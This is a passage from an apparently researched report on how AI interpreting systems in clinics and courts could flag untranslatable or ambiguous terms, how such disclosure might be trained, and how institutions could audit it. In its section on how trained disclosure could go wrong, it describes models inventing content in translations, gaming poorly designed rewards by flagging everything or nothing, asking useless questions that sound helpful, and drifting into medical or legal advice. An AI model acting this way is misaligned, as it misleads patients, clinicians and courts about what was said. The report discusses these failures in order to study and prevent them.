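| Transcript of the French | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors in the English | 70.0% | 38.5 |

Highlights produced the most correct answers but the lowest score, because people sent off almost anything with a highlight. Han and colleagues call this over-reliance and prefer the transcripts. But the score depends on the game's penalties. People lost 3 of the 12 available points for sending off one sentence out of four, and a further 6 for missing a serious error. In a hospital, a minute with a telephone interpreter costs a couple of dollars and a wrong dose could kill someone, so sending off too many sentences may be better than sending off too few.

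The benefit also varied with how much French people knew, which the averages don't show. Transcripts raised the average score of people with intermediate French from 30 to 57. For people with only basic French, who are the most like a doctor who knows no Spanish, transcripts lowered both measures and highlights raised both. Each of those groups had only four or five people, though, so this is weak evidence at best. The highlights were also probably better than any a live system could produce, because the software had a correct English version to compare with.

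Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026), in *OUVIA*, tested a different kind of feedback, which told speakers whether the other person had understood. They had 174 people record short requests in English, about half of them on health, and one of four systems translated each recording into Portuguese. Portuguese speakers answered questions about the translations, and bilingual checkers marked their answers and graded the translations. The original speakers rated each translation from 1 to 5 for satisfaction, trust and willingness to use it, before and after seeing these results.

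| Speakers | Rating before seeing the results | Rating after | Rated 4 or higher at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Americans | 4.06 | 3.87 | 66% |
| Black Americans | 3.68 | 3.48 | 49% |
| Native Hindi speakers | 3.76 | 3.35 | 43% |

Every group had been too optimistic. The Hindi speakers lowered their ratings most, which was reasonable because the checkers had graded their translations lowest. After the researchers adjusted for the translation system and several other factors, the differences between the three groups were no longer significant overall, although some remained among the women. The recordings were scripted and made in quiet rooms, so real conversations would probably be translated less well.

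The final ratings correlated more strongly with the share of questions answered correctly (0.63) than with the checkers' overall grades (0.56) or any automatic score (0.42 to 0.49). People apparently care most about whether the details got across. A doctor can get similar evidence without software by asking patients to say in their own words what they will take and when. According to *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025), clinicians who use translation apps already improvise checks, such as back-translation and watching the patient's non-verbal reactions. The paper calls for interactive tools to test whether the two sides understand each other.

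### Flags in live conversation

The closest thing to a trial of flags in live interpreting dates from 2012. In *Active Error Detection and Resolution for Speech-to-Speech Translation*, Prasad, Kumar and colleagues described a system for English and Iraqi Arabic, built with US military funding, that asked the speaker about doubtful words before translating them. For example, if the speaker said "Does the town have enough tanks", the system could ask whether they meant armoured vehicles or storage tanks. If it could not translate something, it told the English speaker why, and the speaker could then rephrase or say "Go ahead" to have it translate anyway. The system resolved 47% of the errors in conversations designed to provoke them.

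*Error-Tolerant Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Kumar, Hewavitharana and colleagues, 2015) reports a controlled trial of a later version. In each of nine pairs, an English speaker and an Iraqi Arabic speaker sat in separate rooms with a glass wall between them and worked through tasks such as finding out how much damage a disaster had done. Each pair spent one two-hour session with clarification requests switched on and another with them off.

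| | Requests off | Requests on |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations held | 125 | 113 |
| Average length | 378 seconds | 396 seconds |
| English speaker's turns per conversation | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Arabic speaker's turns per conversation | 8.5 | 9.7 |

Six judges rated the conversations. On average, the requests improved neither the translations nor the speakers' success in reaching their goals, and people took about 15% more turns.

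The main reason is probably the detector, which caught only 30% of misrecognised words in English and 24% in Arabic. It also raised false alarms. When one speaker began a sentence with "yeah", the system said it might not be able to translate the word and asked whether it was a name. The system made 420 requests in 113 conversations, an average of nearly four each.

The trial covered mishearing, not ambiguity or untranslatable terms, and current speech recognisers are much better. It still gives a useful idea of the delay. Four short questions added about 18 seconds to a six-and-a-half-minute conversation, which most clinics could accept if the questions were good. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with a current AI interpreter and real patients or court users.

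### Do people want the explanation?

In all of these experiments, the feedback was mainly about errors. For terms with no exact equivalent, the best evidence comes from the ranking study by Bremerman and colleagues. Bilingual people recruited online ranked seven English versions of a Spanish or Japanese sentence. One was GPT-4o's ordinary translation, and the others each used one of the six strategies from the first section. Three people ranked the versions of each of 650 sentences, and a version scored 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

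Translations with an explanatory note had the highest average score, though their lead was clearer for Japanese than for Spanish. Offering several options did best for words that are less specific in one language than in the other, so it would suit a word like *mama*. Borrowing the original term scored lowest on average, and raters often said such translations felt incomplete or wrong. That counts against leaving *ataque de nervios* in Spanish without an explanation, although borrowing did better for words tied to customs.

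Raters ranked notes higher when they imagined a textbook than when they had no setting in mind, and lower, though still high, when they imagined a film. The ordinary translation ranked lower in both settings than with no setting in mind. Some raters may have ignored the instruction to imagine a setting, since their comments did not mention the setting.

The study had no clinical or legal setting and covered only translation into English. The raters could also read the originals, so they already knew what the plain translation left out. A psychiatrist relying on the translation would not know this, and might value the note more or find it distracting during an interview. The study also did not measure whether people would act correctly on a note they liked.

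### What a usable flag contains

The physicians in the study by Mehandru and colleagues said they most wanted a yes-or-no verdict on each translation, the location of any error, and error categories that made medical sense. The verdict is the riskiest of these, judging by how often the physicians followed a wrong one. None of the three includes guidance on what a doctor should do next.

A better flag would state what is uncertain, give the possible meanings if there are any, and suggest a next step. For the examples in earlier sections, it might look like this:

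| Words | What is uncertain | Possible meanings | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mama*, in a family history | Which relative the patient means | Mother or aunt | Ask the patient which woman had the illness |
| *Si me hace algo*, at a court counter | Who might do the harm | He, she or you | Ask the visitor who they are afraid of |
| *Ataque de nervios* | English has no exact term | None that fits fully | Ask the patient to describe what happened |
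| "No contest" | The driver may not know this plea | None needed | Ask the clerk to explain what the plea does |
| "Liver disease", heard badly | Whether the software heard "liver" | "Liver" or "liberty" | Ask the doctor to repeat it |

The software could ask the speaker most of these questions itself, so the doctor wouldn't have to read a note and think of a question. It should still make clear that the questions are its own, as human interpreters must. A percentage such as "72% confident" would be a poor substitute for these questions.

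### Spoken or on screen, and for whom?

No experiment seems to have compared spoken flags with on-screen ones in interpreting. A spoken flag reaches people who are examining a patient, cannot read well or cannot see the screen, but everyone has to wait while it plays. An on-screen note takes no speaking time and can sit beside the doubtful phrase, but it is easy to miss. A sensible compromise would be to speak the flag when the meaning of the doubtful phrase could change a decision, and to show other flags on screen.

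The person holding the device is usually the doctor, clerk or police officer, who is therefore most likely to see a flag. Most of the research also focuses on that side of the conversation. Mehandru and colleagues tested physicians but no patients. Ki and colleagues tested people sending translations, and note that their feedback would need to be adapted for recipients. Explanations would have to be in the recipient's language, and a back-translation into English wouldn't help someone who reads only Spanish. The 2012 military system asked questions only of the English speaker and translated the Iraqi speaker's words without asking any. The 2015 version corrected this.

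Failing to show flags to the patient or defendant is a serious fault, since they are often the only people who can resolve the doubt. The driver who read "no hay competencia" needed a warning in Spanish more than the clerk needed one in English. In court, a note that only the judge can see would be even worse, because neither lawyer could challenge it and it might not enter the record.

### False flags and false reassurance

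Users may respond to too many flags by acting on all of them, as Han's participants did, or by ignoring them. Ignoring them seems more likely over months of use, particularly if only one flag in four is right, as in the last section's example. The experiments were too short to show this, since Ki's participants typically finished in 15 minutes and the Iraqi Arabic sessions lasted only two hours. The risk that users will start ignoring flags is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. Hospitals could reduce it by interrupting only for doses, allergies, consent and other matters where a mistake would do serious harm.

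False reassurance is better documented. In Mehandru's study, the software gave its top grade to 14 Chinese translations, and the bilingual physicians judged four of them inadequate. In Ki's study, participants saw the message "AI did not detect any errors" when the highlighting software found nothing. That message may be true even when the translation contains a dangerous mistake, but a worried neighbour could easily take it as a guarantee.

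Removing the message would help only a little, because people who are used to flags will take the absence of one as a sign that the translation is sound. A doctor who has seen the system flag *mama* may assume that it would also have flagged *nervios*. The safest course is to check the most important details whether or not a flag appears, for example by asking the patient to repeat the dose and timing of a prescription.

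## How could a system be trained to disclose approximations?

Asking a patient to repeat a dose can catch an unflagged mistake, but it won't help a psychiatrist learn that *ataque de nervios* has no English equivalent. The system has to disclose this itself, and nobody seems to have trained an interpreting system to do so. Researchers have tried some of the likely methods on translation and others only on chatbots.

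| Method | What researchers have done so far |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Tried on translation, including questions to a simulated user |
| Glossaries | Tried on translation, to get terms right |
| Fine-tuning on interpreters' interventions | Proposed only |
| Preference training on annotated translations | Proposed only |
| Rewarding useful clarification requests | Tried on question answering and household tasks |
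| Handing over to a human interpreter | Offered by one developer, with no published test |

### Three decisions instead of one

Bremerman and colleagues propose, but have not built, a three-step process that is a good starting point: identify the mismatch, choose a strategy that suits the setting, and write the sentence. They suggest that a system could choose the strategy while generating the translation, or revise a finished translation wherever a detector had found a mismatch.

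A developer could train and check each step separately, but failures would accumulate. If a system recognises 80% of mismatches, chooses a suitable strategy for 90% of those and words 95% of the results properly, only about 68% of the passages that need a flag will get a good one.

Live speech requires a way to ask the speaker for clarification, which is missing from the scheme because all six of its strategies are ways of writing a translation. If this became the seventh strategy, the system would first ask the patient in her own language, then go through the three steps again with her answer. When to ask would depend on the setting. The system should ask about *mama* in a family history, but "my mother" may be good enough in a chat about the weekend.

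### Instructions and glossaries

The easiest method is to instruct a general language model in an interpreter's duty, for example: "If a word has no equivalent, tell both people, ask the speaker to explain it, and translate the answer." *Interactive-Chain-Prompting* (2023) tested a similar approach. A language model received examples of ambiguous sentences with questions about them, then wrote its own question about each new sentence, such as one containing an ambiguous "you". A second model, standing in for the user, answered using extra context, and the first model then translated the sentence. This is probably the closest precedent for clarification in translation, although a real patient may not understand the question.

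Instructions are less reliable for teaching a model *when* to ask. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) told models how many points they would lose for each clarifying question. Raising the penalty from 0 to 20 points should have made the models ask less often, but Gemini 2.5 Flash went from asking 24% of the time to about 50%. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 34% to 22%, and newer models may do better still.

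More reasoning does not necessarily help. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) found that models asked for very little clarification at higher reasoning settings, apparently because they spent the extra effort improving their answers. Madge and colleagues found that reasoning led to more questions in Minecraft, so the effect probably depends on the task.

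A glossary can add knowledge that the model lacks. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, distinguish the ambiguity in a question from the ambiguity that a particular model can recognise. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has one answer for the 1967 film and another for the 2016 film, but a model that knows only one of them won't recognise the ambiguity. Similarly, a model that hasn't learned that Marshallese speakers may call an aunt *mama* won't notice that the word is ambiguous, however well its developer has trained it to ask questions. A glossary entry could list both meanings and instruct the system to ask which woman the patient means. An entry for *ataque de nervios* could include a description approved by clinicians.

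Looking up every word would add delay and irrelevant material. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) describes a translation model trained to decide when to look up idioms and background knowledge. It did better than versions that always or never looked things up. On idioms, it scored 17% to 21% better than the version that always looked things up on MQM, which grades translations by marked errors. The training was meant to improve translations rather than flag problems, but similar training could presumably teach a system when to consult a list of problem terms.

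### Learning from interpreters' interventions

Sperber and colleagues suggest that further training could teach systems to imitate how human interpreters prevent and recover from errors. In *fine-tuning*, a developer continues training an existing model on examples of the desired behaviour. For interpreting, each example would pair what a speaker said with what a good interpreter did next, such as saying, "The interpreter did not understand the name of the drug."

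Good training examples are scarce because recordings of medical consultations are confidential, and in many of them the interpreter rarely intervenes. Human interpreters also guess, so a model trained on their transcripts would learn some of that guessing.

Translators' explanations are easier to find. *PETra* (2025) collects them from European Parliament proceedings and TED talks by looking for words in a translation that match nothing in the original. In one case, "Adlai Stevenson" became "twice Democratic opponent of Eisenhower". Such examples could help a model learn which references need explaining. However, a reader could easily take the added words for the speaker's own, so a model trained on these examples might learn to add explanations without disclosing them. For medical use, someone would have to rewrite the explanations as announced notes.

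Developers can also train a system on invented conversations. *SpeakRL* (2025) introduces 25,000 synthetic dialogues that include clarification turns, and trains a model to keep its private reasoning about uncertainty separate from the question it asks. An interpreting system needs the same separation, because a patient should hear "Which woman do you mean?" without the system's reasoning about Marshallese kinship.

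It is uncertain how well a model can learn when to ask questions by imitating examples. *AgentAsk* (2025), which concerns AI agents working in teams, argues that imitating logged cases can't teach a model when not to ask. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) reports more encouraging results. In conversations that needed two questions, a model trained on examples stopped after the right number 89% of the time, compared with 65% for one trained by a reward method called ArCHer. In those that needed three, the model trained on examples did so 67% of the time, compared with 34% for the ArCHer model.

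Transcripts of interpreting are difficult to use as training data because they don't show whether an interpreter who raised no flag judged one unnecessary or missed the problem. Experienced interpreters would have to review the transcripts and mark where not flagging was right.

### Preference training on annotated translations

Instead of showing a model one correct response, preference training shows it two and specifies which is better. Bremerman and colleagues suggest that their rankings of translations could support a common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO). It minimises

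$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(r_p \mid h)}{\pi_0(r_p \mid h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(r_r \mid h)}{\pi_0(r_r \mid h)}\right)$$

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *r<sub>p</sub>* is the preferred response and *r<sub>r</sub>* is the rejected one. *π* is the model's current probability of giving a response, *π<sub>0</sub>* is its probability before this training, and *β* controls how strongly the training changes the model. *σ* converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

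Suppose the preferred response includes a note explaining *ataque de nervios*, and the rejected one translates the term as "panic attack". Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the note and halves that of "panic attack", the loss falls to 0.22 (with *β* = 1). The model also becomes more likely to explain similar terms in notes.

The existing rankings are not suitable on their own because they cover only sentences meant to be untranslatable. A model trained only on them would see many cases where a note is preferred and none where an ordinary sentence needs no note. A developer should add many sentences like "Take a seat", with the plain translation preferred, and have clinicians or court staff do some of the ranking.

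### Rewarding questions by what happens next

Su and Cardie suspect that ordinary preference training may discourage asking for clarification. Raters usually compare single replies, and a complete answer looks better than a question even if the answer rests on a wrong guess. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) therefore rated each question by the answer it eventually led to.

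For an interpreting system, their method could use four simulated patients who say that their *mama* had breast cancer. Three mean their mother and one means her aunt.

1. The system tries translating immediately. "Mother" is right for three of the four.
2. It also tries asking which woman the patient means. Each simulated patient answers, and the system translates with that answer in hand. If all four translations are right, the question wins by 100% to 75%.
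3. The developer uses the result as a preference pair for DPO.

If all four patients had meant their mother, the two responses would tie. Zhang, Knox and Choi break ties in favour of answering directly, so that a model does not learn to ask unnecessary questions.

The test used factual questions, not translation. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well answers from Llama 2, an open model, matched the answers different users expected.

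| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 |
| Always asks, with questions rated on their own | 28.3 |
| Always asks, with questions rated by the final answer | 32.8 |
| Chooses whether to ask, rated by the final answer | 24.3 |

With this method, the model learned what to ask better than when to ask. The version that could choose whether to ask agreed with human labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. This is a serious weakness for interpreting, where most sentences need no question.

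Berant and colleagues addressed it by including the cost of asking in the reward:

$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \times \text{questions} - \beta \times \text{words}$$

The model receives both penalties, *α* and *β*, along with each query. A clarifying question is worth asking if it would raise expected accuracy by more than *α* points. After training, Google's small Gemma 2 model asked for clarification on 40% of ambiguous queries and 26% of clear ones. With instructions alone, it had asked on 67% and 65%, hardly distinguishing between them. The trained model also responded sensibly to penalties not seen in training. A hospital could therefore use one model throughout, with a low penalty for questions during consent to surgery and a high one during small talk.

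*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) adds a reward for each individual question. A separate model estimates the probability of the right result before and after the user's reply, and the reward is based on

$$\log \frac{P(\text{right result after the reply})}{P(\text{right result before the reply})}$$

If the patient means her aunt, and her reply raises the probability of "aunt" from 20% to 95%, the reward for the question is 1.56. If the reply doesn't change the probability, the reward is 0, even if the question was polite. The separate model stays fixed because the reward could otherwise drift as the model in training changed.

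Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid training. Their program lists what the user might mean, simulates replies to possible questions, and asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On simulated household tasks, such as making breakfast for someone with unstated preferences, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Simulating replies takes computing time, which could be a problem in conversation.

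The program also asks less often when users can easily correct its mistakes afterwards. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but an interpreting system should rarely rely on corrections from a patient who knows no English.

All four of these experiments used simulated users. To adapt the methods to interpreting, a developer would need speakers whose intended meaning is known, such as actors working from a written family tree. Some speakers should misunderstand the question or refuse to answer it, as real patients do.

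### Handing over to a human

When a translation is uncertain, it is sometimes best to call a human interpreter. Bremerman and colleagues suggest that a classifier could send untranslatable sentences to human translators and leave the rest to software. *Translate Smart, not Hard* (2025) applies a similar idea to cascades of translation systems, using predicted quality to decide which sentences to pass on. In a live conversation, handing over the whole topic would usually make more sense than handing over one sentence, because the interpreter needs the context.

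*READY or Not* (2026), which concerns AI agents in business, distinguishes a correct answer of "cannot be determined" from a decision to send the case to a human. "The Spanish does not specify who would do the harm" is a correct statement about "si me hace algo", and the clerk can resolve it by asking. A muffled answer about consent to surgery may need an interpreter even if the software's best guess is probably right. Developers should therefore train and score these two responses separately. The system should also pass on the doubtful words and their possible meanings, so the interpreter doesn't have to start over.

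### When is a flag worth the interruption?

Sperber and colleagues think that the biggest challenge may be choosing when to use such strategies. A simple rule follows from comparing the expected cost of a flag with the expected cost of silence. Let *p* be the chance that silence will mislead someone, *L* the harm if it does, *e* the share of that harm a flag would prevent, and *c* the cost of interrupting. Silence then costs *pL* on average. A flag costs *c* plus the harm it fails to prevent, *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Flagging is better when

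$$c + p(1-e)L < pL \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \times e \times L > c$$

so the system should flag whenever *p* exceeds *c*/(*eL*). *Value of Information* (2026) proposes the same kind of comparison for AI agents in general, asking a question only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost.

Let *c* = 1 stand for one short question, which takes about five seconds. If a misunderstanding would be as bad as 50 such interruptions and a flag would prevent 60% of the harm, the threshold is 1/(0.6 × 50), or about 3.3%. Other situations give very different thresholds. The values below are illustrations, and a hospital or court would have to set its own.

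| Situation | *c* | *e* | *L* | Flag if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk about the weekend | 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 83% |
| An ordinary symptom | 1 | 0.6 | 50 | 3.3% |
| A drug dose | 1 | 0.6 | 500 | 0.33% |
| A plea in court | 5 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1% |

The plea has a higher threshold than the dose, even though a mistake in the plea would do more harm, because flagging it stops the whole court and an explanation may still leave the defendant confused. At a threshold of 0.33%, the system would flag so many doses that confirming every one would be simpler.

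A system can use the same calculation to choose between kinds of flag. Suppose an on-screen note about the ordinary symptom carries a penalty of 0.2 and prevents only 30% of the harm, because people often miss it. Then the best choice is silence when *p* is below 1.3%, a note between 1.3% and 5.3%, and a spoken question above that. If *L* is 1,000 and calling a human interpreter carries a penalty of 20 but prevents 95% of the harm, handing over is better than asking a question once *p* exceeds about 5.4%.

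The rule treats flags as independent, but each false flag makes people less likely to heed the next one. A careful developer would increase *c* to account for this.

### Why the probability must be right

The rule works only if *p* is *calibrated*, meaning that about three of every 100 unflagged passages to which the system gives a *p* of 3% mislead someone. If the system estimates 1% for an ordinary symptom when the truth is 5%, it will stay silent, at an average loss equal to half an interruption. If it estimates 5% when the truth is 1%, it will interrupt, at an average loss equal to 0.7 of an interruption.

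Zhang and colleagues note that language models tend to be well calibrated after their initial training but lose that calibration when developers train them on human preferences. Preference training could therefore teach a model to write good notes while making its estimate of *p* worse. A developer could afterwards correct the estimates for each language separately, using passages with known outcomes.

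Very low thresholds are hard to verify. To be 95% confident that unflagged interpretations of a dose mislead fewer than 1 in 300 patients, a hospital would need to check about 900 of them and find no misunderstandings.

The estimate must also cover more than the translation. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026), a comparison of human and machine interpreting between English and Chinese, attributes a substantial proportion of the remaining major errors in planned speech to speech recognition. None of the five systems it tested marked changes of speaker, and when two people's words run together, the meaning can be reversed. Suppose a sentence has a 2% chance of misleading someone through mishearing, 1% through ambiguity and 1% through a missing equivalent. If these are independent, the total is

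$$p = 1 - 0.98 \times 0.99 \times 0.99 \approx 4\%$$

This is above the 3.3% threshold, although none of the three risks is on its own.

### How trained disclosure could go wrong

A badly designed reward can produce a system that flags everything or nothing. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) shows the same pattern in models that could call a translator before solving a problem. Rewarding only correct answers made the model call the translator increasingly often, whether or not it needed to. A fixed penalty for each correct answer that used the translator suppressed the calls. The best version adjusted the reward according to how useful translation was likely to be for that problem. For flags, this means applying the full penalty to a needless question about the weekend and little or no penalty to a useful one about an allergy. *AgentAsk* instead limits questions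 by counting recent ones, which is risky in a clinic because three questions about small talk could reach the limit just before the patient mentions penicillin.

The system may also invent its explanations. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, describe additions that language models made in commercial translation. In one, the Dutch translation of an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" named North Korea, which may have been a good guess but was not in the original sentence. One of their detectors flags two or three consecutive words in the translation that match nothing in the source, so it misses single-word additions.

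Vasileva and Sim also count a model's comments on its own translation as errors, though they recognise that some explanations help readers. A filter based on that definition would delete an honest note about *nervios* along with invented content. It would be better for the system to output the translation and the note separately, so that the translation can be checked for additions and the note can be checked against an approved glossary. If the glossary has no entry, the system should ask the speaker what the term means instead of writing its own explanation.

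A model may also learn to add flags only because they sound professional. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, one model's questions did not improve its accuracy, which was 78.2%, compared with 79.2% for a model that never asked. Most of its questions offered to add an item to the shopping cart or help with something else, and only a handful tried to find out which object the user meant. Rewarding a question by how much the reply changes the result should discourage this. Contrasting examples would also help keep the model from flagging a word wherever it appears. It should ask about "My *mama* had breast cancer" but not about "my *mama*, who gave birth to me at sixteen, had breast cancer," where the added clause makes the meaning clear.

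Finally, notes can turn into medical or legal advice. None of these experiments tested for this, but it is a clear risk because general language models have learned from a lot of text that gives advice.

| Term | Acceptable note | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| *Ataque de nervios* | "This term has no exact English equivalent. Please ask what happened." | "The patient probably has panic disorder." |
| *Mama* | "This can mean mother or aunt. Please ask which." | "The patient should have a genetic test." |
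| "No contest" | "The driver may not know this plea. Please explain it." | "This is safer than pleading guilty." |

Fantinuoli proposes that systems prefer the "least-invasive choices" where the stakes are high. In preference training, a developer could use the notes in the middle column as preferred responses and those in the right column as rejected ones. A stricter method would limit the system to templates that doctors or lawyers have approved. The notes would be less flexible, but a hospital could read every possible wording in advance. In an American courtroom, the system would need the judge's permission before giving even an acceptable note.

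## How can a hospital or court test whether a system discloses?

A hospital or court needs to know how often a system produces a good note about a term like *ataque de nervios* when nobody has prepared it for that term, and how often it interrupts unnecessarily. A vendor can easily demonstrate one good note, but that doesn't measure either rate. Nobody seems to have published a test that does so for AI interpreting, but a hospital or court could run one with actors and qualified interpreters.

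### Writing the scripts

To test a system in Spanish, for example, a hospital could write 20 conversations of 36 lines each. Each conversation would contain three planted lines that need a flag, three *matched controls* that resemble the planted lines but need no flag, and 30 ordinary remarks, for totals of 60, 60 and 600. A court could do the same with conversations at its counter.

| Problem | Planted line | Matched control | What the system should do |
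|---|---|---|---|
| Untranslatable term | "Me dio un ataque de nervios" | "Me dio un dolor de cabeza" ("I got a headache") | Say that English has no exact term and ask what happened |
| Ambiguity | "Tendré miedo si me hace algo" | The same words, just after the speaker has complained about her brother | Ask who might do the harm |
| Unfamiliar plea | "You could plead no contest" | "You could plead not guilty" | Tell the clerk that the listener may not know this plea |
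| Muffled word | "Take fifteen milligrams", with a cough over the end of the number | The same sentence without the cough | Ask whether the dose is fifteen or fifty |

Without controls, a system that flags everything would get a perfect score. For example, a system that asks about every missing subject would catch the second planted line but fail its control.

The actors need to know facts about their characters as well as their lines, so that they can answer a good system's questions. For example, the actor playing the woman at the counter should know who the woman is afraid of. Recordings can't answer questions, which is one reason to use live actors for most of the test.

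Some of the conversations should also be improvised. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* compared five commercial systems with 26 human interpreters on a prepared speech by Rishi Sunak and an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The best system conveyed the meaning of the speech about as well as the better humans, but no system came close to them on the interview. A hospital that tests only scripted conversations will therefore probably overrate its system. It could also give actors a situation and a phrase to include, and let them improvise the rest.

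The test should use the actual device in a room with the usual amount of noise. Briva-Iglesias recommends testing spoken systems from end to end, because a speech recogniser and a translation model that each work well alone can still distort a message when combined.

### Agreeing on what needs a flag

Before anyone tests the software, five qualified interpreters should read the scripts separately, mark each line they would flag, and write down what they would say. A line could count as planted if at least four mark it, and as a control if no more than one does. The hospital should rewrite or drop lines marked by two or three, because it can't fairly penalise a system over a line that interpreters disagree about. A court needs its own panel because its interpreters follow a different code.

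The panel should answer "Would you stop here, with this patient?" rather than "Should interpreters explain cultural terms?", because people's answers can change when the question is about a specific situation. *What do the metrics mean?* (Downie and Moorkens, 2026) reviews a study in which people described interpreters as uninvolved conduits when asked about interpreting in general. When asked about the event they were attending, the same people wanted interpreters to explain culture-specific terms and clear up misunderstandings. In another survey the paper cites, only 6% of legal professionals saw interpreters as cultural experts, yet 47% wanted them to convey the meaning of culture-bound expressions.

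Raw agreement between interpreters will look high whatever they do, because most lines need no flag. If two people each mark 10% of lines at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>c</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. If the two interpreters agree on 94% of lines, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.67, which is decent but not excellent. A much lower value would mean the instructions or scripts need more work.

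### A human baseline

Other human interpreters, who have not seen the scripts, should then interpret the same conversations. Nobody has measured how often human interpreters disclose, so without this comparison a hospital can't tell whether a system that catches 75% of planted lines is better or worse than its current service.

British police guidance on generative AI takes a similar approach. The College of Policing's *Validation and verification* advises forces to compare a tool with a person doing the same task, or with their current method, and adds, "You are not looking for perfection." It suggests showing an expert both versions in random order and asking which is better. Preference alone would be a risky test of interpreting, because an expert might prefer a smooth sentence to one with an awkward but necessary question. Scoring against the panel's list avoids this problem.

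The result depends on which humans the system is compared with. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* kept its 14 professionals separate from its 12 advanced students. In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026), the interpreters had completed four-week courses, and none held certification from the main national board. A hospital whose real alternative at night is a bilingual nurse should also test bilingual nurses and report their results separately.

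A test should also give human interpreters and software the same audio. Feinberg and colleagues gave the interpreters the original recordings, but a researcher read the passages aloud to the app. To test muffled words, a hospital could play the same clip to the interpreters and the app.

The cost is manageable. If each conversation takes ten minutes, six interpreters would need 20 hours in total. At the telephone rates that California's court commission found in 2017, their time would cost about $1,800 to $2,400 per language, plus pay for the actors and raters.

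### Scoring a flag

A system may notice a problem and still ask a useless question. *HerHealthEval* (2026), a study of how models understand women's health questions, notes that researchers treat recognising uncertainty, identifying the missing information, asking for it and using the answer as distinct abilities. An audit should score them separately too, and also check when the flag arrived and who received it. The results might look like this:

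| Test, applied in order | Planted lines that pass, of 60 |
|---|---|
| The system flagged the line | 45 |
| It also explained the problem correctly or asked the right question | 40 |
| It also did so before the listener had to act | 36 |
| Both parties also received the flag in their own language | 27 |

These figures are invented, but they show how a vendor could truthfully advertise 75% when only 45% of the disclosures were complete. The audit should separately record whether the system used the speaker's answer. If the patient replies "my aunt" and the system still uses "mother" in the English, asking the question did not correct the translation.

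The script needs a deadline for each planted line so that testers can judge timing, such as when the doctor writes down the family history or the defendant answers the charge. The hospital should also record the sound and both screens throughout. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* scored the final text on the screen, which made sense for a study of meaning. In an audit of disclosure, that method would miss the fact that a correction appeared only after the doctor had acted. In a mock American hearing, the system should lose marks if it explains a term without asking the judge's permission.

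Wrong explanations should be scored as a separate category. Telling a psychiatrist that *nervios* is a heart condition is worse than saying nothing, so it should not count as a successful flag.

Bilingual raters should do the scoring after practising together on lines outside the test. Singh and colleagues chose not to calibrate their raters because they wanted first impressions, which helps explain the poor agreement, particularly on clarity (0.25). They also lost raters to fatigue, so short sessions would help. Presenting everything as text, or having one actor read it all, would hide from raters which flags came from software.

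Each rater should see a mixture of human and machine output. In the Google Translate experiment, one researcher checked the app's passages for language errors and the other checked the interpreters'. If one researcher was stricter, that accounts for part of the difference between the app and the interpreters. The effect was probably small, since the two had agreed well on a trial sample (a kappa of 0.85), but mixing the output takes no extra work.

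A language model could do a first pass of the evaluation, but its ratings should not be final without a check against human raters. Korybski, Broś and Szupica-Pyrzanowska (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o in *Comparing Human and AI-Assisted Evaluation of Interpreting Performance*. According to *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, the model did not consistently reproduce trained evaluators' error annotations. Newer models may do better.

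### What 60 planted lines can prove

If a system flags 45 of 60 planted lines, its rate is 75%, but another 60 lines of the same kind would give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval estimates the range in which the true rate plausibly lies:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of lines, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 63% to 84%, which is narrow enough to reject a system if the contract requires 90%, but too wide to tell a fairly good system from a mediocre one.

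A system with a perfect test score can still miss disclosures. If its true rate of missed disclosures is *q*, the chance of no misses in 300 planted lines is (1 − *q*)<sup>300</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 1%, so a system that catches all 300 could still miss one in a hundred. After a perfect score on 60 lines, the true miss rate could be nearly 5%.

Running the same lines again is useful, because a language model may flag a line on one run and not on the next. But five runs of 60 lines don't amount to 300 lines. With *m* runs of each line and a correlation *ρ* between runs, the effective number is

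$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If *ρ* is 0.6, the 300 results are worth about 88 separate lines. Ten conversations that all turn on *mama* have the same weakness.

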